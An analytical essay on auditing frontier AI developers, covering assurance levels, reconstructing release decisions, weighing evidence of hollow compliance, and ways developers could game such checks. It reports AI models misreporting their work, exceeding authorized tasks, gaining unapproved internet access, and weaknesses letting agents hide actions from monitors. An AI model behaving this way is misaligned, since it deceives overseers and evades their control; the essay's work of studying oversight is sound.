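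Inspectors can't rely on reports alone. For the most demanding audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rewards for employees who disclose theft or unaccounted computing power, but staff can report only what they notice. In Ontario's care homes, reported incidents prompted three-quarters of the inspections in one sample, and inspectors on such visits usually checked food and nutrition only if relevant to the incident. *What Gets Measured Gets Counted* cautions that few complaints do not necessarily mean low risk or good compliance.

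### A high score before an outbreak

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon producer, a "superior" rating of 96 out of 100. Later that summer, *Listeria* from its cantaloupes infected 146 people and killed 30 of them, Meat+Poultry reports. Investigators for a US House committee then examined the audit.

A private auditor found three major deficiencies at a cantaloupe farm before a Listeria outbreak and still gave it a nearly perfect score, according to SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds*. The farm had bought a used piece of equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012).

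Members of the committee also objected to the standard. *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012) explains that the audit had not covered the FDA's guidance or the industry's best practices. More random samples or surprise visits would not have helped much if the auditor was comparing the farm with the wrong list. Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that a representative of an auditing company told investigators its audits were not intended to help clients improve food safety standards. Retailers had often relied on such audits to ensure food was safe.

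The same gap could arise at a frontier developer if customers took a clean audit against a weak safety framework to mean that the model was safe.

### Tracing one release decision

An auditor could apply these methods to a developer by choosing one release and reconstructing the decision from dated records. For example, if the framework requires biology results before an executive approves a release, the auditor could check whether the results are dated before the approval.

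| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| March 2 | First draft of the risk report, with biology results marked as pending |
| March 4 | A tester's message that a broken tool spoiled half the runs, asking for another week |
| March 5 | Second draft, which concludes that the model gives novices little help |
| March 6 | An executive approves the release |
| March 9 | The test log shows that the repeat runs have finished |
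| March 10 | The developer releases the model and publishes its system card |

Every sentence in the system card could be accurate. The tests finished before the release, and the scores may have been low. But the executive approved the release three days before the repeat runs ended, and an inspector could learn this only from the internal dates.

The auditor would first ask what evidence supported the change between the two drafts. The half of the runs that worked may have given a clear answer. If someone wrote down that reasoning by March 6 and the executive saw it, the control arguably operated. If no one gave that explanation until the auditor asked, the control probably didn't operate.

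The auditor should separately trace the tester's objection to find out who read it, who answered it, and whether it reached the executive before the approval. In a private conversation, the tester might reveal that the records show an extra week the team never got. The auditor could then regrade a sample of the answers, compare the log with the computing records, and check whether anyone had the power to reverse the decision on March 9 if the new results had been bad.

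Some records will be missing, and an honest company may have lost them. But if a company withholds records without an adequate reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends assuming the worse explanation, as financial auditing standards allow.

A developer may make only a few major release decisions a year, so an auditor with enough time should trace all of them, including decisions to use a model widely inside the company. Random sampling is better for test runs, alerts and access requests, which number in the thousands.

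### Four levels of assurance

How much of this testing an auditor can do depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
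| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their inner workings; any system, process or decision; internal safety messages | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
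| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Most of the methods in this section need at least AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can test a model and read the company's documents, but takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read its release checklists and records of objections, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then report that the company followed its approval procedure for a particular release. Auditors would probably discover the March example at AAL-2 but not at AAL-1.

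A claim that a developer has "passed an independent audit" means little unless it states the audit's assurance level. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

The top two levels were not yet feasible, for three reasons. One is that an AAL-3 auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing, yet an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard with a small change to the software. Proving that nobody did so is much harder than checking the records a company supplies.

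Secrecy is the second obstacle, because the details that would prove compliance are often the ones a thief or competitor wants. Cryptography might let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but current methods need too much computing power for models this large. Researchers have tested a related method for confidential evaluations, but only on small models that no company was selling.

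An auditor's conclusion can become outdated within minutes if someone changes a filter, so auditors need monitoring that detects such changes and that the company can't manipulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Embedded evaluators are a less technical way to provide some of the monitoring, and they have precedents in American banking and nuclear power.

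### Box-ticking, secrecy and staff time

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could turn into box-ticking. Companies will work toward the checklist if standards are rigid, and it may be out of date within months, while loose standards mean companies can look for an agreeable auditor and auditors can cut corners. The paper proposes keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change, under an oversight body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their credentials. That body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether the second auditor reached the same conclusion.

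This would catch careless auditing but might miss a shared blind spot. Two auditors using the standard applied at Jensen Farms could both have given it 96 out of 100. Auditors also need the freedom to investigate problems outside the original scope, which makes audits harder to compare.

Deep access increases the risk of leaks, since every outsider who can see a model's weights or its biology test questions could leak them. Companies considering a merger handle similar problems with "clean rooms", where a few approved people read sensitive files under supervision. A developer could also divide the material among several auditors, although an auditor who sees only the test logs may not notice that the logs contradict the approval records. Access to internal messages may also make staff more careful about what they write down. A tester who expects an auditor to read the March 4 message might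 raise the objection by phone instead, leaving no written record.

Inspections also take time from the work they are supposed to protect. Danish doctors complained that preparing for accreditation kept them from patients and produced too much documentation, which is partly why the accreditor tested surprise visits. At a developer, audits could take the same few specialists away from testing, as reporting can. An auditor can reduce this burden by relying mostly on records the team already keeps for its own work. Those records are also better evidence, because nobody wrote them for the auditor.

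## Judging by decisions and reaching a verdict

An auditor who traces a release decision learns whether the developer followed its procedure. The decision itself is also evidence, especially when it was expensive. To show why, the invented figures below compare what an action costs a developer, in millions of dollars, with what the developer gains in reputation.

| Action | Cost | Reputation gained | Who would do it |
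|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | 1 | 3 | Any developer, even one that places no value on safety |
| Delay a release | 20 | 5 | A developer that values the added safety at more than 15 |
| Delay a release during a public scandal | 20 | 18 | A developer that values the added safety at more than 2 |

A judge can learn little about a developer's priorities from a published report, because every developer benefits from publishing one. Delaying a release is much stronger evidence, unless a scandal has made the delay less harmful to the developer than going ahead. For every decision that involves a sacrifice, a judge should therefore ask whether a written commitment, an evaluation or a public incident caused it.

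### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

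A written commitment also applied. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had put its commitment to slow or stop "into action". But it had restricted its frontier models' use of tools immediately after the attack and did not decide that Astra might be Critical until August 7, so the incident was probably the main cause of the pause.

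Experts told Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company making a gesture might accept two lost weeks but would be reluctant to take on a continuing expense of that size. The monitoring is therefore arguably better evidence of commitment than the pause, provided an outsider can confirm that it runs.

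OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, which puts the start of the pause at September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet access to September 2, which may be a misprint. If the date is correct, OpenAI took 18 days to pause training, and a judge should ask for the incident log.

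In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

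Jain referred to a bar, not to a clause in a written commitment. The main duties in OpenAI's 2025 framework depend on a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, not on how honestly it reports its work. The decision is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its compliance with a written commitment.

An evaluation seems to have caused this decision, and outsiders could not have known the results. That makes it the strongest of OpenAI's three, though OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and still had a new flagship to sell. It was also under heavy scrutiny and announced the decision a day before its developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

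OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and that it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. To learn whether the shelving led to a safer model, a judge should check how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the tests its predecessor failed and whether OpenAI ran them the same way.

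California sued OpenAI at about the same time. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the case could uncover internal records of how often OpenAI went ahead after a warning, which its announcements about pauses do not show.

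On November 30, Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

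A written promise to pause does not seem to have forced Anthropic to delay training, since the company had dropped its core pledge in February. Amodei says no single evaluation or incident forced the delay either. This could make the delay unusually good evidence of sincerity, but there were other pressures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that Anthropic's own models had broken into three organizations during tests. METR had also recently reported how fast the company was accelerating its work, and Amodei was asking for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

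Anthropic made the announcement 11 days after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut, so the news could no longer endanger the sale, though it could still hurt the share price. Training is now due to begin in January. Until then, anyone judging the announcement can check only whether Anthropic has moved staff to safety work and built the more secure computing systems it described.

### How often developers respond to outside findings

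Companies announce some of their costly decisions but have less reason to announce that they ignored a warning. Starting the count from the warnings avoids this problem. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 18, 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

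The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse. Each had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

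The study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A silent fix would count as no response under this definition. Let *f* be the share of findings that developers fixed and *d* the share of those fixes that they documented and attributed. The study can observe only the product of the two:

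f × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14.

The study's figure doesn't show what share of the findings developers fixed, because we don't know what share of their fixes they documented. If they documented every fix, they fixed only 14% of the findings. If they documented half, they fixed 28%. They could even have fixed everything and documented one fix in seven.

A fix can leave no trace for ordinary reasons. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers often test a model, repair it and test it again before release. A company might also fix ten problems with one round of training and credit none of the people who found them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* points out that AI lacks software security's culture of reporting flaws and has limited channels for reporting them. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

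Selection could bias the figure either way. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies largely control what outsiders assess and what becomes public. The public findings make developers look worse than they are if companies fix most problems before anyone publishes them, and better if companies keep their worst unfixed problems out of public reports.

The researchers are right to conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. That is a serious failure of accountability, and they recommend formal rules on response, repair and follow-up like those for food, drugs and finance. But the limited evidence doesn't establish that developers ignored 86% of the risks.

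A judge could find out more by picking some of the 154 findings at random and repeating the original tests on the developer's current model. If a fault is still there, the developer has not fixed it effectively. If it is gone, the developer should be able to produce a dated record of the change, since a newer model may have lost the fault by accident.

A recent case shows how the study's method could miss a company's response. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. If OpenAI told only the evaluators, the study's method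 would count this as no response, even if every patch works.

### Combining several weak signs

A judge rarely has one decisive piece of evidence and usually has to combine several weak ones. A likelihood ratio gives the strength of a sign, as it did for a single test result. Here it is the probability of seeing the sign if compliance is hollow, divided by the probability of seeing it if compliance is not. Suppose a judge finds four signs in one release, with these invented ratios:

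| Sign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The safety report came out late | 1.2 |
| The tested and released versions differ, with no explanation | 2 |
| The developer set no result that would count as failure | 2 |
| Outside findings have no public answer | 1.5 |

The late report has a low ratio because careful developers also miss deadlines, and unanswered findings have a fairly low one because the Belfer Center's results suggest that they are common everywhere. If the judge starts from even odds and the signs are independent, the ratios multiply:

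1.2 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 7.2.

Odds of 7.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 7.2/8.2, or 88%, that compliance is hollow.

The signs are probably not independent. A rushed launch could delay the report, leave no time to retest the final version, push aside the discussion of failure levels, and keep staff from answering outsiders. Suppose hollow developers rush 60% of their launches and other developers rush 30%. If all four signs appear together after every rushed launch and never otherwise, the correct ratio for all four together is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The probability is then 67%, which is easier to defend than 88%.

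A judge can sometimes tell which figure is closer to the truth by looking for a sign that the rush to launch does not explain. If outsiders published their findings a year before the launch and the developer still had not answered them, the lack of an answer warrants a separate ratio of 1.5. This brings the combined ratio to 3 and the probability to 75%.

The same calculation should include favorable evidence. Suppose the developer also gave up a profitable release because of an internal test, and that hollow developers do this a third as often as others. The 2 to 1 odds that it is hollow then fall to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. A report delivered on time would barely change the odds. If 30% of hollow developers and 25% of others are late, the ratio is 1.2 for a late report and 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, for one on time.

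The starting odds also matter. A judge who thinks only one release in five involves hollow compliance would end at 64% if the signs are independent and 33% if a rush explains them all. The method is mainly useful for preventing this kind of double counting. Nobody has measured these ratios or the starting odds for real developers, so a judge should treat the result as a check on their own reasoning and never publish it as a finding.

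### Four possible verdicts

A verdict should cover one commitment and one release.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Substantive | The developer ran tests that a dangerous model would probably have failed, on the released version or a close match. A bad result changed a decision, or records show who would have acted on one. |
| Incomplete but sincere | The developer did real work that left a serious gap. It disclosed the gap without being forced to, or spent money or time on closing it. |
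| Hollow | The developer met the checkable terms, but the work could not have served their purpose. It also passed over a better method that it knew about and could afford, and a shared innocent cause does not explain the signs. |
| Cannot be determined | The public evidence fits more than one of the other verdicts. The judge can name the record that would settle the matter and who holds it. |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports a substantive verdict only on whether an internal test of the model's behavior can stop a release. No one can determine whether OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found until someone outside the company repeats the attacks.

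"Cannot be determined" is likely to be the most common honest verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The US government's testing center, one public source of information, has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why.

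Embedded evaluators could settle some of these cases, but only if they can see how staff reached a decision. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies in the same piece that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

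A developer may withhold records because it prefers an undetermined verdict to a bad one. The judge should therefore publish its request for records, the date and the developer's answer. An unexplained refusal is a further sign of hollow compliance, though a modest one, because companies also refuse for legal and commercial reasons.

### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can accuse a developer whose work was sound or reassure the public about one whose work was hollow. Let *A* be the harm from a false accusation, *R* the harm from false reassurance, and *p* the probability that compliance is hollow. Accusing has an expected harm of (1 − p)A and reassuring has one of pR, so accusing is the better choice when

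p > A / (A + R).

If a false accusation is four times as harmful as a false reassurance, the judge should accuse the company only when the probability of compliance theater is above 80%. If the reverse is true, the threshold is 20%. In the example with four signs, 88% is above the 80% threshold and 67% is below it, so whether the signs share a cause could decide whether the judge accuses the company.

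A judge has more than two options, however, and each requires a different level of confidence. Asking for a test log does little harm to an innocent company, so a 20% probability of compliance theater may be enough. A regulator might want 50% before ordering an outside retest. A fine or a public accusation of bad faith needs a much higher probability, because people can lose their jobs and other developers may respond by disclosing less.

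People who fear an AI catastrophe often put *R* far above *A*. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* places the burden of proof on developers and points out that the UK's AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments. On this view, "cannot be determined" should be enough to stop a release.

That position is reasonable for a licensing body deciding whether to allow a very dangerous model. It is a poor rule for judging whether a company acted in bad faith, because missing evidence would then count as proof of guilt against every developer whose records are confidential.

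### How developers could game these checks

Developers can tailor their behavior to any published method for detecting compliance theater. They could publish every report on time, label every version, and set failure levels that no plausible model would reach. If a regulator rewarded the kind of response the Belfer Center counted, a company could attribute a minor filter change to each finding. Its rate of documented responses could rise from 14% to 100% while most of the faults remained.

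Decisions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, but a company could still announce a release date it never expected to meet and later present the delay as caution. A judge should look for evidence that the company had planned to meet the date, such as signed contracts or computing capacity it had already booked.

A test based on a known incident is especially easy for a developer to target. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement. But later that month OpenAI shelved the next Astra model partly because it strayed outside its authorized tasks, so a perfect score on one such test is weak evidence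 of how a developer's future models will behave.

Training can also remove a warning sign without removing its cause. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes investigating whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A model that has learned not to attack the servers in a familiar test may still attack them in a setting that looks different.

Four measures can slow this kind of gaming.

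**Random selection** leaves a developer unsure which of its claims an inspector will examine closely. Suppose it has made 12 commitments and 4 are hollow. An inspector who picks 3 at random for a full investigation will miss all 4 with probability

(8/12) × (7/11) × (6/10) ≈ 0.25.

The developer therefore has about a 75% chance of getting caught, even though the inspector checks only a quarter of the commitments. If the developer knew in advance which 3 the inspector would check, it could fix only those.

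**Rotating tests** means replacing some questions or tasks before developers can tune a model to them. But when the score changes, nobody can tell whether the model or the new test caused it. Evaluators can keep a small private set of tasks constant for comparison and rotate the rest.

**Holding back some criteria** makes it hard for companies to prepare for a particular check. For example, an inspector might not announce that they will compare computing records with the reported number of test runs. This works only until the first company learns about the check, and secrecy also makes it easier for a biased inspector to invent a reason for an unfavorable verdict. The inspector should therefore deposit the full list of criteria with an outside body before the investigation starts, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

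**Outcome checks** examine the result the paperwork is supposed to produce. An evaluator can repeat an attack that once worked, along with variations the developer has not seen. The easiest way to pass a good outcome check is to fix the problem, although a developer may still patch only the version of the attack it knows.

Companies can fairly object to some of this. A developer cannot plan its testing or advise its staff on the law if it learns the rules only after breaking them. Random selection is the least unfair of the four, because everyone faces the same odds and the duties remain public. Secret criteria are the most troubling, particularly when a verdict can lead to a fine.

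The duties and penalties should be public and stable, but the choice of records, test questions and inspection dates can stay confidential until the inspection. Drivers similarly know the speed limit but not where the police will be waiting. If a hidden check reveals a problem, the inspector should investigate, but base any penalty only on a breach of a published duty. The developer should see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the verdict becomes public.
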